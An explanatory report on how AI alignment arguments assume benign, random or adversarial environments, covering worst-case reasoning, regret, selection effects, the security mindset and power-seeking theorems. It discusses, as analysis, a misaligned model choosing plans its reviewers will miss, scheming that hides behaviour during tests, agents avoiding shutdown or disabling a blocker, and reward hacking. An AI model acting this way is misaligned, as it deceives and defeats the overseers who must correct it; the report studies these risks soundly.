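# Benign, Random and Adversarial Environments: What Arguments about AI Alignment Assume

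## Three ways to assume what a system will meet

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers and users want, and of what may happen when they do not. Much of the field consists of arguments that a certain system, or a certain way of building systems, will be safe or dangerous. Every such argument assumes something about the situations the system will meet. The benign assumption is that they are harmless. The random assumption is that chance picks them, so bad ones turn up about as often as their share of the total implies. The adversarial assumption is that something picks them because they make the system fail. A conclusion that holds under one of these assumptions can fail under another.

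In this report, an agent is any system that acts, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. The environment is everything that an argument treats as given from outside the system under study, including the system's inputs, the effects of its actions, errors in the objective it pursues, and other agents. This is broader than the everyday meaning. For example, a chatbot's environment includes its users and any flaws in the scoring that its developers used to train it.

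*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of simulated worlds for studying unsafe behaviour, includes a test problem in which the best strategy depends on whether the environment is random, friendly or hostile. An agent enters a room with two boxes, one of which holds a reward. In the white room, chance decides which box, so the agent should learn which one holds the reward more often. In the green room, a friend guesses the agent's next choice from its earlier ones and puts the reward there, so the agent should choose either box and stick to it. In the red room, a foe makes the same guess but puts the reward in the box the agent seems least likely to open. Sticking to one box fails there because the foe can predict it, so the agent should choose unpredictably.

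### One loss function, three operations

Write ℓ(π, x) for the loss, or damage, when a system with policy π meets situation x. The three assumptions then amount to three things one can do with this function:

- Benign: look at ℓ(π, x) only for x in H, a set of harmless cases.
- Random: take the expected loss, E[ℓ(π, x)], where x comes from a probability distribution D that does not depend on where π fails.
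- Adversarial: take the largest loss, max ℓ(π, x), over all x in a stated set S.

The benign assumption has a second form, in which mistakes occur but someone can always correct them, so none does much harm in the end.

Suppose a system fails on one in a million possible inputs. The same system's chance of failing depends on which inputs it receives. If users send only the kinds of input that the developers tested, and none of those causes a failure, the system never fails. If inputs arrive at random and independently from the whole range, each has a 0.000001 chance of causing a failure, and the chance of at least one failure in a million inputs is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. With ten million inputs, it is above 99.99%. If a user can find an input that causes a failure and wants to send it, failure is certain.

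Testing does not easily reveal which case applies. A thousand random tests have about a 0.1% chance of hitting the fault, and developers would need roughly three million for a 95% chance. The adversarial figure assumes that the user can find the fault without relying on guesswork. A user who only guesses will need a million tries on average.

Developers of language models face the same problem. As *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out, they test on far fewer queries than users will later send, so a behaviour absent from every test can still appear in use. The paper estimates the probability that each test query elicits the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates how the largest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries. With 1,000 test queries, one can measure the growth between the top 1% and the top 0.1% and use it to predict the top 0.001%, which a deployment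 of 100,000 queries would reach. The forecasts were accurate for deployments orders of magnitude larger than the test set, and for behaviours as different as giving out dangerous chemical information and seeking power. But the extrapolation works only if later queries resemble the test queries, so it does not cover someone who deliberately searches for the worst query.

The random and adversarial assumptions differ in whether the environment responds to the policy. Even under the random assumption, D may be full of hard cases. *Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) defines this response on a sliding scale. Its example is a slot machine with two arms, exactly one of which pays out in each round. A number β sets how strongly the machine reacts to the player's strategy. At β = 0 it ignores the strategy, at positive values it helps the player, and at negative values it works against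 the player. A player who chooses an arm by tossing a fair coin each round wins half the time, whatever the value of β. A player who pulls one arm 500 times and then the other 500 times uses each arm just as often, but by the paper's formula wins about 72% of rounds at β = 1, 50% at β = 0, 28% at β = −1 and 13% at β = −2. The results differ because the second player is more predictable, which matters only when the machine reacts to the strategy.

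### The worst case of what?

The result of the adversarial formula depends on what the set S contains, so "safe in the worst case" has no definite meaning until S is specified. If S contains only the tested kinds of input, the worst-case loss of the one-in-a-million system is 0, the same as under the benign assumption. If S contains every input the system can accept, the worst-case loss is 1. If S also includes the possibility that someone cuts the power or bribes an engineer, no system passes.

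Researchers in computer security call such a statement a threat model. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), it should normally cover the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and a claim of robustness without one is either impossible to refute or trivially false. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) adds a detail that is easy to miss, namely whether the attacker chooses the starting input or has to work from one that comes from ordinary data. In the second case the measure mixes two operations:

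E[ max ℓ(π, x + δ) ], with x from D and δ from a set of permitted changes.

For example, the attacker might take a randomly chosen photograph and alter it too slightly for a person to notice. Such an attacker might never break the one-in-a-million system, because the input that makes it fail may be nowhere near the randomly chosen ones.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training against worst-case alterations as overly conservative and proposes probabilistic robustness, an intermediate standard that lets a system fail on a small proportion of the possible alterations. This is reasonable when alterations occur at random, but it offers poor protection against a capable attacker. Under a similar rule that tolerated failure on one input in 100,000, the system that fails on one input in a million would pass, even though an attacker who can choose any input can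 break it every time.

The choice of S also brings probability into worst-case reasoning. When people leave a possibility out of S, it is usually because they judge it too unlikely.

### Why no learner does well in every world

A system that learns from data cannot perform well in every conceivable world, so we cannot demand this by making S as large as possible, even though that might seem safest. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, which the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert set out in 1996 in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Suppose each input in a finite set has a true label of yes or no, and a learner sees some of the labels and has to predict the others. If we average its error on the unseen inputs over every possible labelling of the whole set, with equal weight on each, the result is 1/2 for every learner. When all labellings are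 equally likely, each label is in effect a separate toss of a fair coin, so the labels already seen carry no information about the rest.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a version small enough to check by hand. On three successive mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule is right every time in one history, wrong once in three, wrong twice in three, and wrong every time in one. Every rule's error rate is therefore 1/2 when averaged over the eight histories, so a rule that expects tomorrow to resemble today does no better on average than one that expects the opposite.

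The theorem also applies to cross-validation, an accepted scientific practice of choosing among methods by how well each predicts data held back from it. Under the uniform average, a scientist who deliberately picks the method with the worst score does as well as one who picks the method with the best.

People disagree about what this implies for real learners. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, following earlier critics, argue that a uniform average over all worlds is a worst-case assumption for a learner, even though it looks neutral and random, because it describes a universe in which the past carries no information about the future. They say anyone who calls all algorithms equivalent must first justify that distribution. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denies that the theorem is an argument for assuming a uniform distribution. He treats the uniform distribution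 as a tool for proving things about other distributions, and says an algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the distribution of problems it actually meets. He adds that pointing out that the real distribution is not uniform doesn't by itself show which algorithm to use. One possible answer, from *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), is that the problems people care about share a good deal of structure, and neural networks tend towards solutions with that kind of structure.

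The two sides disagree much more about who has to justify their position than about the mathematics. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also state a weaker result that doesn't require a uniform average. For any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly while some other learner does well. No such learner can therefore achieve low loss in every conceivable world, so demanding this gives no reason to prefer one to another.

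### Regret

A different measure rescues worst-case reasoning. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best achievable result, or of a stated reference policy, in the same situation:

regret(π, x) = ℓ(π, x) − min ℓ(π′, x), with the minimum over the policies π′ that serve as the comparison.

An adversary gains nothing here by making a situation hopeless, because even the best policy fails in it. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with two policies and two situations, scored by payoff (higher is better).

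| Policy | Payoff in situation 1 | Payoff in situation 2 | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

A designer who looks only at the worst payoff picks A, which never achieves anything, to avoid losing one point in a situation where no policy could gain. A designer who minimises the largest regret picks B. Dennis and colleagues use this second rule as a training aim. Averages can also mislead. In their second example, one policy earns 75 in each of five situations, which counts as success, while others earn 100 in four situations and 0 in the remaining one. The uniform average favours the policies that sometimes fail, by 80 to 75. Minimising the largest regret favours the steady policy, whose largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for the others.

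Low regret is also achievable against a true opponent, within limits. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) describes a decision maker who chooses between two actions in each of T rounds with advice from N experts, while an adversary decides which action was right. No method can guarantee fewer than T/2 mistakes, the score of a coin toss, but the decision maker can come close to matching the best expert. The decision maker gives every expert a weight of 1, multiplies an expert's weight by (1 − ε) after each mistake, and in each round follows an expert picked at random in proportion to weight. If the best expert makes L mistakes, the decision maker's expected number is at most (1 + ε)L + (log N)/ε. With ten experts, L = 1,000 and ε near 0.05, that is about 1,096. The choice must be random because an adversary who can predict the choices can make every one of them wrong,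 while the better of two experts who always disagree is wrong in at most half the rounds.

Low regret means only that a decision maker does nearly as well as the best policy it is compared with. If the best expert is wrong half the time, a decision maker who matches it is also wrong about half the time. The set of comparison policies must also be limited. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that an adversary with no constraints can choose the right answer in each round by a coin toss, and then no learner does better than guessing. Theorists therefore restrict the comparison policies and sometimes the adversary, who may, for instance, be allowed to choose a spread-out distribution of inputs but not the exact input.

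### Where an assumption can sit

Hazan's framework also restricts the adversary by requiring losses to stay within fixed bounds. Otherwise the first loss could be so much larger than all later ones that the learner would never recover. The adversary can still freely choose which action turns out right, but the argument makes the benign assumption that the learner can recover from any single mistake.

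Such mixtures are common, so a reader has to check which part of an argument each assumption applies to. The table lists six such parts. They include the system's goals when an argument takes them as given, and the trained model when the argument is about a training method or a test, because the method or test then has to handle the model.

| Place | Benign | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
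| Inputs | Only tested kinds arrive | They come from a fixed distribution | Someone picks the input that causes failure |
| Effects of actions | Mistakes are reversible | Lasting damage follows at some fixed rate | Any untried action may be the irreparable one |
| Errors in the objective | Too small to matter | Noise with a known spread | As harmful as the stated limits allow |
| The agent's own goals | What the designers intended | A draw from a range of possible goals | The most harmful goal in that range |
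| The trained model | Behaves in use as it did in tests | A draw from the models that training could yield | The worst model that would pass the same tests |
| Other agents | Help, or stay out of the way | Act without regard to the system's policy | React to the policy in order to defeat it |

Plaut and colleagues' own model combines several of these entries. An adversary can choose the inputs and, within limits, the payoffs, and mistakes can be irreparable. These assumptions are about as hostile as any in learning theory. The model also makes benign assumptions, namely that the learner can consult a mentor who truthfully shows what they would do, and that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. The guarantee depends on both sets of assumptions. It would fail if the mentor sometimes lied, since the learner has no other source of feedback.

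Good performance in one row is also weak evidence of good performance in the next. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran four language models through text versions of the gridworlds without special training. In the problem with the friend and the foe, the models averaged between 22 and 38 points out of roughly 40. Another problem has no opponent, but the safe path past a lake of lava can shift by a single cell. There, all four averaged below zero, from about −7 to −55. Part of this failure may have little to do with the shift, because Çağatan and Zhao attribute one model's errors to unreliable tracking of its position on the grid.

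## Bad luck, selection and opposition

Alignment arguments often conclude that something will go about as badly as it can. Three different situations can support that conclusion. The first is bad luck, where most of the available options are bad, so even a fair draw will probably produce a bad one. The second is selection, where a process that keeps the highest scorers can turn small scoring errors into large ones. The third is opposition, where something is working against the people who want a good outcome. All three can end in the same disaster, but a precaution that works against one may do nothing against another.

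Suppose half the policies that training could produce are aligned, and training does not favour either kind. The chance of getting an aligned policy is then 50%, and it rises to 99% if 99% of the possible policies are aligned. The usual training method adjusts a network in small steps to reduce a measured error, and it does not search for dangerous models. A misaligned policy that could pass every test therefore matters only in proportion to how often training produces it.

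Suppose that training has produced a misaligned model, and that a team of reviewers checks each plan it proposes. The model has 1,000 harmful plans available, of which the reviewers would catch 990. If it proposed one at random, they would stop it 99% of the time. If it can predict which plans they would miss, it proposes one of those ten. Reviewers who would catch 999 do no better if the model can still find the remaining plan, but they do help if searching is difficult or if failed attempts expose the model.

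The random and adversarial assumptions can both be right about the same system, the first about how training produces the model and the second about what the model does afterwards. Some people argue that scheming (behaving well under observation in order to gain power for a hidden aim) is likely by counting the ways training could lead to it. This treats training as a random draw, so they need to estimate what proportion of the possible outcomes are schemers.

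A small share of bad policies is also less reassuring when developers train many models. If each training run has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous model, 300 independent runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one.

### Six reasons to assume the worst

Alignment researchers give at least six reasons for reasoning about the worst case, and each justifies something different.

| Reason | Example | What it justifies |
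|---|---|---|
| Opposition | A misaligned model looks for plans that reviewers will miss | Expecting failure if a weakness exists and the opponent can find it |
| Mostly bad options | Most policies that training could find are misaligned | Expecting failure about as often as the share of bad options implies |
| Generality | A cryptographer assumes that someone reads every message | Working on the hardest version of a problem |
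| Marginal impact | A researcher who expects success studies the scenarios where it is in doubt | Choosing where to work |
| Many small risks | Any one of a hundred unlikely accidents would be enough | Adding up the risks and removing the ones that are cheap to remove |
| Planning fallacy | People underestimate how hard projects will be | Correcting forecasts by about the size of past errors |

Whether it matters that a scenario is far-fetched depends on the reason for considering it. If there is an opponent, an action's strangeness is little reassurance, because the opponent may be looking for exactly such actions. A critic has to show that nobody is searching, that no harmful action exists, or that one is too hard to find. If the worry is that most options are bad, the two sides should argue about what proportion are bad. Someone who assumes the worst for generality or marginal impact can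 agree that the scenario is unlikely, since neither reason involves predicting that it will happen.

Cryptographers reason from generality when they design a code on the assumption that someone intercepts every message. Most messages have no eavesdropper, but a code that is secure under constant interception also works when nobody is listening. In the notation used earlier, if the largest loss over S is at most ε, then the expected loss is at most ε under every distribution on S. But a small expected loss under one distribution does not limit the largest loss, because that distribution may give the worst cases very little weight. Some alignment researchers likewise design training methods on the assumption that they cannot inspect a model's internal workings. They may well expect to have tools for this, but want a method that works without them.

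The marginal impact of effort can depend on how likely a project already is to succeed. Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* describes a project with odds of 1,000,000 to 1 against it. Advice that improved these odds fivefold would raise the chance of success from 0.0001% to 0.0005%, which is hardly worth anyone's time. The same fivefold improvement would take a project from 15% to about 47%. This reasoning assumes that the chance of success follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, on which a small amount of progress adds about 25 times as much to the chance of success at 50% as it does at 1% or 99%.

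A researcher therefore has a reason to study scenarios worse than expected if they think disaster unlikely, and better than expected if they think it likely. Researchers with opposite forecasts could end up working on the same scenario, so the choice of problem is weak evidence of a researcher's forecast. The calculation also leaves out how many other people are working on each scenario and how much worse some failures are than others.

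Small risks accumulate even when they are independent. With a hundred such risks of 0.5% each, the chance that at least one occurs is 39%. People can also underestimate a risk by imagining it too specifically. It sounds improbable that a terrorist would join the team that labels training data and corrupt the data, but a resentful employee, a software fault or an intern's mistake could do the same damage.

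### Selection without an opponent

In *Optimization Amplifies*, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant (2018) argues that any optimisation, hostile or not, can greatly magnify small probabilities and errors. Optimisation here means searching through many options and keeping an extreme one. For example, a number drawn from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, has about a 0.003% chance of exceeding 4, but the largest of a million such numbers almost always does.

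Strong selection can also make the outcome depend on a tiny difference in the target. In Garrabrant's example, someone draws random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps the one farthest from 0.499. 1 is slightly farther from this target than 0 is, but moving the target to 0.501 reverses that. The number kept is always either the largest or the smallest in the sample, and the table gives the chance that it is the largest.

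| Numbers drawn | Target 0.499 | Target 0.501 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 7% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

Changing the target hardly matters with ten draws, but with ten thousand it moves the result from one end of the range to the other. Someone who tried both targets on small samples would reasonably conclude that they were interchangeable.

Garrabrant infers that safety research needs some of the precision of mathematics, and opens with a number puzzle to show how scientists and mathematicians differ. The number 82,000 contains only 0s and 1s in bases 2, 3, 4 and 5. Nobody has proved that no number above 1 does so in every base from 2 to 6. A rough probability estimate suggests that such a number is extremely unlikely to exist, and a search of all numbers up to 2,000 digits found none. Garrabrant would rather bet the world that no such number exists than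 accept a 1% chance of destroying it, but thinks this kind of confidence fails once strong optimisation is involved.

One reader objected that the puzzle supports the opposite conclusion, since even a superintelligence cannot find a number that does not exist. Selection makes rare things turn up more often but cannot create them, so its effect depends on what a small probability describes. If 0.01% of a system's possible actions are harmful, a thorough search will find one. But if there is a 0.01% chance that any harmful action exists, even the most thorough search has only that chance of finding one.

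Selection can make worthless options appear valuable. Suppose a developer compares 1,000 options, each with a true value of 0. Each option's score is its true value plus an independent error drawn from the standard normal distribution. The errors average zero, so no single score is biased. But the top score will average about 3.2, all of it error. The average top score would be about 1.5 with 10 options and about 4.9 with a million.

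Selecting can still get the developer a good option, even if they overestimate its value. If the true values also vary, following the same bell curve as the errors, the top scorer among 1,000 options appears to be worth about 4.6 but is really worth about 2.3.

Whether the errors do any harm depends on which options they favour. Suppose one of the thousand worthless options is replaced by a disaster worth −100, and the test cannot detect the difference, so the disaster's score comes from the same distribution as the others. The disaster is then selected one time in a thousand, and the expected loss is 0.1. Selection exaggerates the winner's value but makes the disaster no more likely than a blind draw would.

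Suppose instead that ten of the options are unfamiliar, and that errors in their scores are typically three times as large. These ten make up 1% of the list but win more than three-quarters of the time. If the dangerous options are also the ones that the test measures least reliably, selection will find them even if nobody intends harm. This is one way a proxy, a measurable objective used in place of what the designer wants, can fail when something optimises it. The result is worse still if an opponent can raise the disaster's score at will, because the disaster then wins every time and the expected loss is 100.

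### The security mindset as an argument

Computer security is the field with the most experience of opposition, and some alignment researchers want to borrow its habits of thought. *The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) introduces these habits with a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering live ants by post. A friend of Schneier's was surprised that a company would post ants. Schneier, a security expert, was more interested that the company would send them to any address a customer wrote down.

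Yudkowsky developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is a fictional conversation between a security professional and a philanthropist. Its argument has three main premises:

1. A complex system has rare failures that its designers do not know about.
2. Something will select for those failures.
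3. The designers cannot anticipate every route by which it could reach them.

The case for a system's safety should rest on as few assumptions as possible, and designers should prefer removing an assumption to defending it.

Yudkowsky illustrates the first two premises with a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. Of about 10^2,400 possible inputs, 10^100 make it misbehave. Trying a billion random inputs a second for a billion years would have a chance below 10^−2,200 of finding one of these, but an attacker who understands the program may still find one. MIRI's dialogue adds that the attacker's hostility matters less than the search, because any systematic pressure towards unusual states could have the same effect. The second premise therefore covers selection as well as opposition.

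The third premise explains why adding more defences can improve security less than expected. Suppose a designer encrypts a file of passwords and protects it with seven keys hidden in seven places. If an attacker had an independent 10% chance of finding each key, they would find all seven once in ten million attempts. But one flaw that lets the attacker read the whole disk exposes every key. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can compute from the password but cannot feasibly reverse. The file then contains no passwords, so the designer no longer has to assume that nobody can read it.

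MIRI applies the same reasoning to an AI system that improves while its operators are asleep. When someone told Yudkowsky that sudden overnight progress was unlikely, he replied that safety should not depend on that guess. The system should measure its own improvement, suspend itself if the improvement passes a set limit, and use new capabilities only after an operator approves them. This removes the benign assumption that progress will be slow, but adds another, that the measurement will stay accurate while the system changes. Yudkowsky accepts that the safeguard might fail because of some other mistake, but prefers that risk to a design that does harm even when it works as intended.

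Yudkowsky also makes a stronger claim in the dialogue, that a system that would hurt people if it suddenly gained enormous power is already in some sense trying to hurt them and lacks only the ability. This does not follow from the three premises, which concern rare failures that selection can reach, not what the system is searching for. A system could also cause harm with its new powers through ignorance of their effects.

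### Can machine learning meet the demand?

Some machine learning researchers object that worst-case demands are usually impossible to meet. The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a learner that predicts well in every conceivable world. Making a language model behave well on every possible input may be beyond current techniques, and defending it against even a restricted attacker can reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. If no system meets a standard, developers can't use that standard to choose between two imperfect systems.

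One reply is that the difficulty depends on what has to hold in the worst case. Accurate prediction in every world is impossible, but low regret is often achievable, and avoiding one clearly defined kind of disaster may be too. For instance, a system can refuse to act when unsure, though this makes it less useful. Garrabrant does not ask for certainty and calls it an impossibly high standard. The aim is to understand AI systems as thoroughly as engineers understand steam engines or rockets.

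Finding the policy with the best worst case can be simple, because only one situation counts for each policy, but that policy may be useless, like the one in the earlier regret example that never achieves anything. Finding a policy whose worst case is acceptable is much harder, and in machine learning there may not be one. Advice to "optimise for the worst case" can therefore be easy to follow and still leave the system unsafe.

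Critics also object that neural networks behave differently from the programs security experts learned on. Changing a single bit can crash an ordinary program, but deleting some random connections in a large network usually makes little difference. Researchers routinely get a better network by doubling its size or its training data, whereas engineers would not expect to improve a rocket just by doubling its fuel. The critics argue that if security intuitions lead people to expect fragility where there is none, those intuitions are a poor guide to alignment.

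The evidence for this objection comes mostly from random or well-meant changes, and a system that tolerates those may still fail when an adversary chooses the changes. Image classifiers that cope with ordinary noise can fail on small alterations computed by an attacker, and superhuman Go programs have lost to simple strategies designed to exploit their blind spots. These cases support the premise that rare failures exist and that a search can find them, but they do not show that a model will do the searching itself. Critics can fairly say that each attack came from outside, rather than from a model pursuing its own aims.

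They also complain about standards of proof. Security researchers generally earn credit by demonstrating a break, while many of the failures that worry alignment researchers have appeared only in toy systems or not at all. People remember a warning that came true and forget the many that did not, which rewards anyone who lists every conceivable danger. Schneier also warned against this in his 2010 essay *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, which says that worst-case thinking brings a certain blindness.

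But MIRI points out that the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, treat any bug that might crash it as a critical hole, even when nobody has shown how to exploit it. A crash proves that their beliefs about the program were wrong. Alignment researchers can likewise use unexpected behaviour as evidence against a specific assumption, without claiming that it would have led to catastrophe. Others can reproduce the behaviour, which also answers part of the complaint about proof.

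Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether developers will be able to learn from failure. Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* argues that nobody can add robustness to a finished system. PayPal, an apparent counterexample, survived its losses from fraud for long enough to learn from them. Its founders did not foresee fraud, but the company later succeeded largely because it was good at fighting it. The dialogue allows for such cases, and accepts that fixing faults as they appear can be sensible when a failure cannot destroy anything important. Those who expect AI developers to get many attempts see alignment as closer to PayPal's position than those who fear an irreversible first failure do.

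Optimists also assume that developers are benign. Pope (2023), in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, advises developers not to reward AI systems for bad actions. A reader pointed out that this advice assumes developers are trying to build an aligned system, and asked what would happen if someone rewarded bad actions on purpose. That case needs a separate answer even if Pope is right about training.

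### Bounding the worst outcome

The worst-case demand has supporters well outside MIRI. Navaie (2026) writes in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that mainstream AI research optimises average performance, whereas alignment must bound the probability and size of the worst outcomes. A 99.9% success rate would be excellent in most of the field, but the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe. The standard is stricter partly because losses may be heavy-tailed, with extreme ones far more common than under a bell curve, and partly because an advanced model might hide unsafe behaviour during tests.

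Ruling out bad luck from a heavy tail takes different evidence from ruling out opposition from a model that hides its behaviour. Aviation has a design target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence through random testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. That is impractical, but a finite amount of testing would be enough. If a model can recognise every test and behaves well whenever it does, no number of those tests will reveal the behaviour it hides.

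Navaie does not propose the aviation figure for AI, because alignment has no comparable failure statistics and AI systems and their uses keep changing. Testing could not give complete assurance for a general-purpose system either, because any set of tests is finite and the system's possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited. The paper instead proposes eight principles for documenting and checking safety claims. The principles are meant to help outsiders find the weak points in a claim, and do not certify that a system is safe.

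Navaie also checked how often alignment papers meet such standards in a pilot study of ten. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and nine substantively discussed the remaining risks or uncertainties. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded all ten papers alone. Because the sample is so small, the 95% interval for worst-case reporting runs from 17% to 69%, so the practice could be rare or fairly common. The interval for independent checks extends only to 28%.

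## Arguments that treat an AI's goals as drawn at random

The best-known account of what a model might gain by hiding its behaviour during tests assumes almost nothing about the model's goals. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made prominent, some things are useful for nearly every goal, so intelligent agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. The usual candidates are staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, and gaining resources, knowledge and better technology. For example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips will make none after someone switches it off, and fewer if someone changes its goal.

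Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, groups most of these things together as kinds of power, and points out that the thesis implies a catastrophe only with two further premises. One is that developers cannot be confident, before releasing a system, that they have trained the tendency out of it. The other is that an AI with superhuman abilities and a desire for power would endanger humanity.

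The thesis also combines two claims, that power would be useful to an agent and that the agent will pursue it, and the first can be true without the second. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the example of a fortune, which would help with many of Gallow's aims but would take too long to acquire. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that money is useful for many purposes, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of arrest, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too. For a catastrophe to follow, many kinds of agent would have to want so much power that getting it would permanently disempower humanity.

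Most attempts to make the thesis precise treat the AI's goals as a random draw. The usual justification is what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that an agent of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. But even if every goal is possible, some may be far more likely than others.

### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved a version of the thesis for a simplified world called a Markov decision process. This world has a finite number of states and actions, and fixed probabilities determine which state follows each action. The agent always knows which state it is in. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time.

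In a simple example, an agent stands at a fork. The left branch leads to one final outcome, A, which might be that the agent shuts down. The right branch lets the agent choose among three final outcomes, B, C and D. Whichever outcome it reaches lasts forever, and nothing that happens before it matters.

The rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. In six of them, A receives the 3 and the agent should go left. In the other 18, the best outcome is on the right. Any four different numbers would give the same split, because only the position of the largest matters.

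The general proof relies on a symmetry. Swapping the labels A and B turns everything the agent could do on the left into something it can do on the right, so the right branch contains a copy of the left. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of A and B makes right better, and no two reward functions become the same one after the swap. So at least as many permutations favour right as favour left. When the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, the theorem compares the sets of outcomes in which it could end up, and it requires that these sets not overlap with each other or with the agent's remaining options.

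Many environments have this structure when the agent can be shut down, because the agent can't reach any other state after shutdown. In Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other outcomes. An optimal player therefore avoids immediate death under most reward functions, though few of those functions resemble the game's real scoring.

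Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the average reward that an optimal agent could obtain from then on:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most total reward the agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. E is the average over possible reward functions. If each outcome's reward is an independent draw between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, the left branch has power 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the right branch has power 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws.

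An agent with more power in this sense can do better on average, but seeking power is not always optimal. In one of the paper's examples, one move keeps three final outcomes within reach, and another leads more directly to two of the three. The first move gives more power (3/4, against 2/3 for the second). But under random rewards the second move is optimal two-thirds of the time, because the best outcome is usually one of those two and the second move reaches it sooner.

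### Why "most goals" is not a forecast

The figure of 18 out of 24 is a 75% probability only if all 24 assignments are equally likely. Turner and colleagues define "most" as a count over permutations and acknowledge in a footnote that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think that one without bad incentives may be hard to find.

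The theorem applies to beliefs about goals as well as to single goals. Suppose a developer has good evidence that an agent will care about only one of the four outcomes, with a 97% chance that it is A and a 1% chance for each of the others. On this belief, the agent has a 97% chance of going left. Permuting the outcomes gives three more beliefs, which put the 97% on B, C or D, so three of the four beliefs favour right. This count is what the theorem implies, but it is not a forecast of what the agent will do, and it gives the developer no reason to doubt the original belief.

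The prediction for the same fork depends heavily on what we assume about goals. Suppose training produces the intended goal, with A on top, 90% of the time, and otherwise produces a random one. The agent then turns right only 7.5% of the time. If training instead makes a consistent mistake and puts B on top 90% of the time, the figure is 97.5%. If someone who wants to cause harm chooses the goal, it doesn't matter how many of the 24 are harmful, as long as there is at least one.

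We can also keep the goals random and change the environment. Suppose a second agent tries to block any agent that takes the right branch, and a blocked agent gets a reward of 0. If the possible rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0 and the agent knows the odds of being blocked, fewer goals favour going right as blocking becomes more likely.

| Chance of being blocked | Goals that favour the right branch |
|---|---|
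| 0% | 18 of 24 |
| 20% | 18 of 24 |
| 50% | 12 of 24 |
| 80% | 6 of 24 |
| 100% | 0 of 24 |

In the last row, the six goals that rank A lowest make the agent indifferent, and the other 18 make it prefer left. So an opponent can make an AI less inclined to seek power. The theorem still holds but doesn't apply here, because the blocked branch no longer contains a copy of the left one. If the agent could disable the blocker without giving anything up, it would have a reason to do so under 18 of the 24 goals.

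Turner and colleagues treat every other agent as part of an environment whose probabilities are fixed. They conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources in ways that leave other agents with fewer, but say that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

### Dropping the optimal policy

Real AI systems rarely follow optimal policies, and they rarely observe everything relevant. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision-making process is retargetable from A, the outcome on the left, to the three outcomes on the right if we can permute its settings so that it favours the right whenever it would have favoured A. The settings might be a reward function or anything else that influences the choice. The condition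 excludes an agent that always goes left whatever its settings, but includes one that picks among the four outcomes blindly, since that agent already goes right three times out of four.

The paper also strengthens the earlier theorem, which guaranteed only that at least as many settings favour right as left. If n different permutations each turn a choice of A into a choice of the right branch, and no two produce the same settings, then at least n times as many settings favour right as left. At the fork we can swap A's reward with that of B, C or D, which gives the ratio of 3 to 1.

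Turner and Tadepalli apply this to *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores rooms and collects treasure. Suppose a learning algorithm can explore the first room, which contains a key, and three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If a key earns more than a sword, the trained agent stays in the first room. If we swap the two rewards, it leaves to fetch the sword. An older algorithm called DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no reward for the sword can affect what it learns. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture from such cases that better learning algorithms are generally more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will tend to produce agents that seek power.

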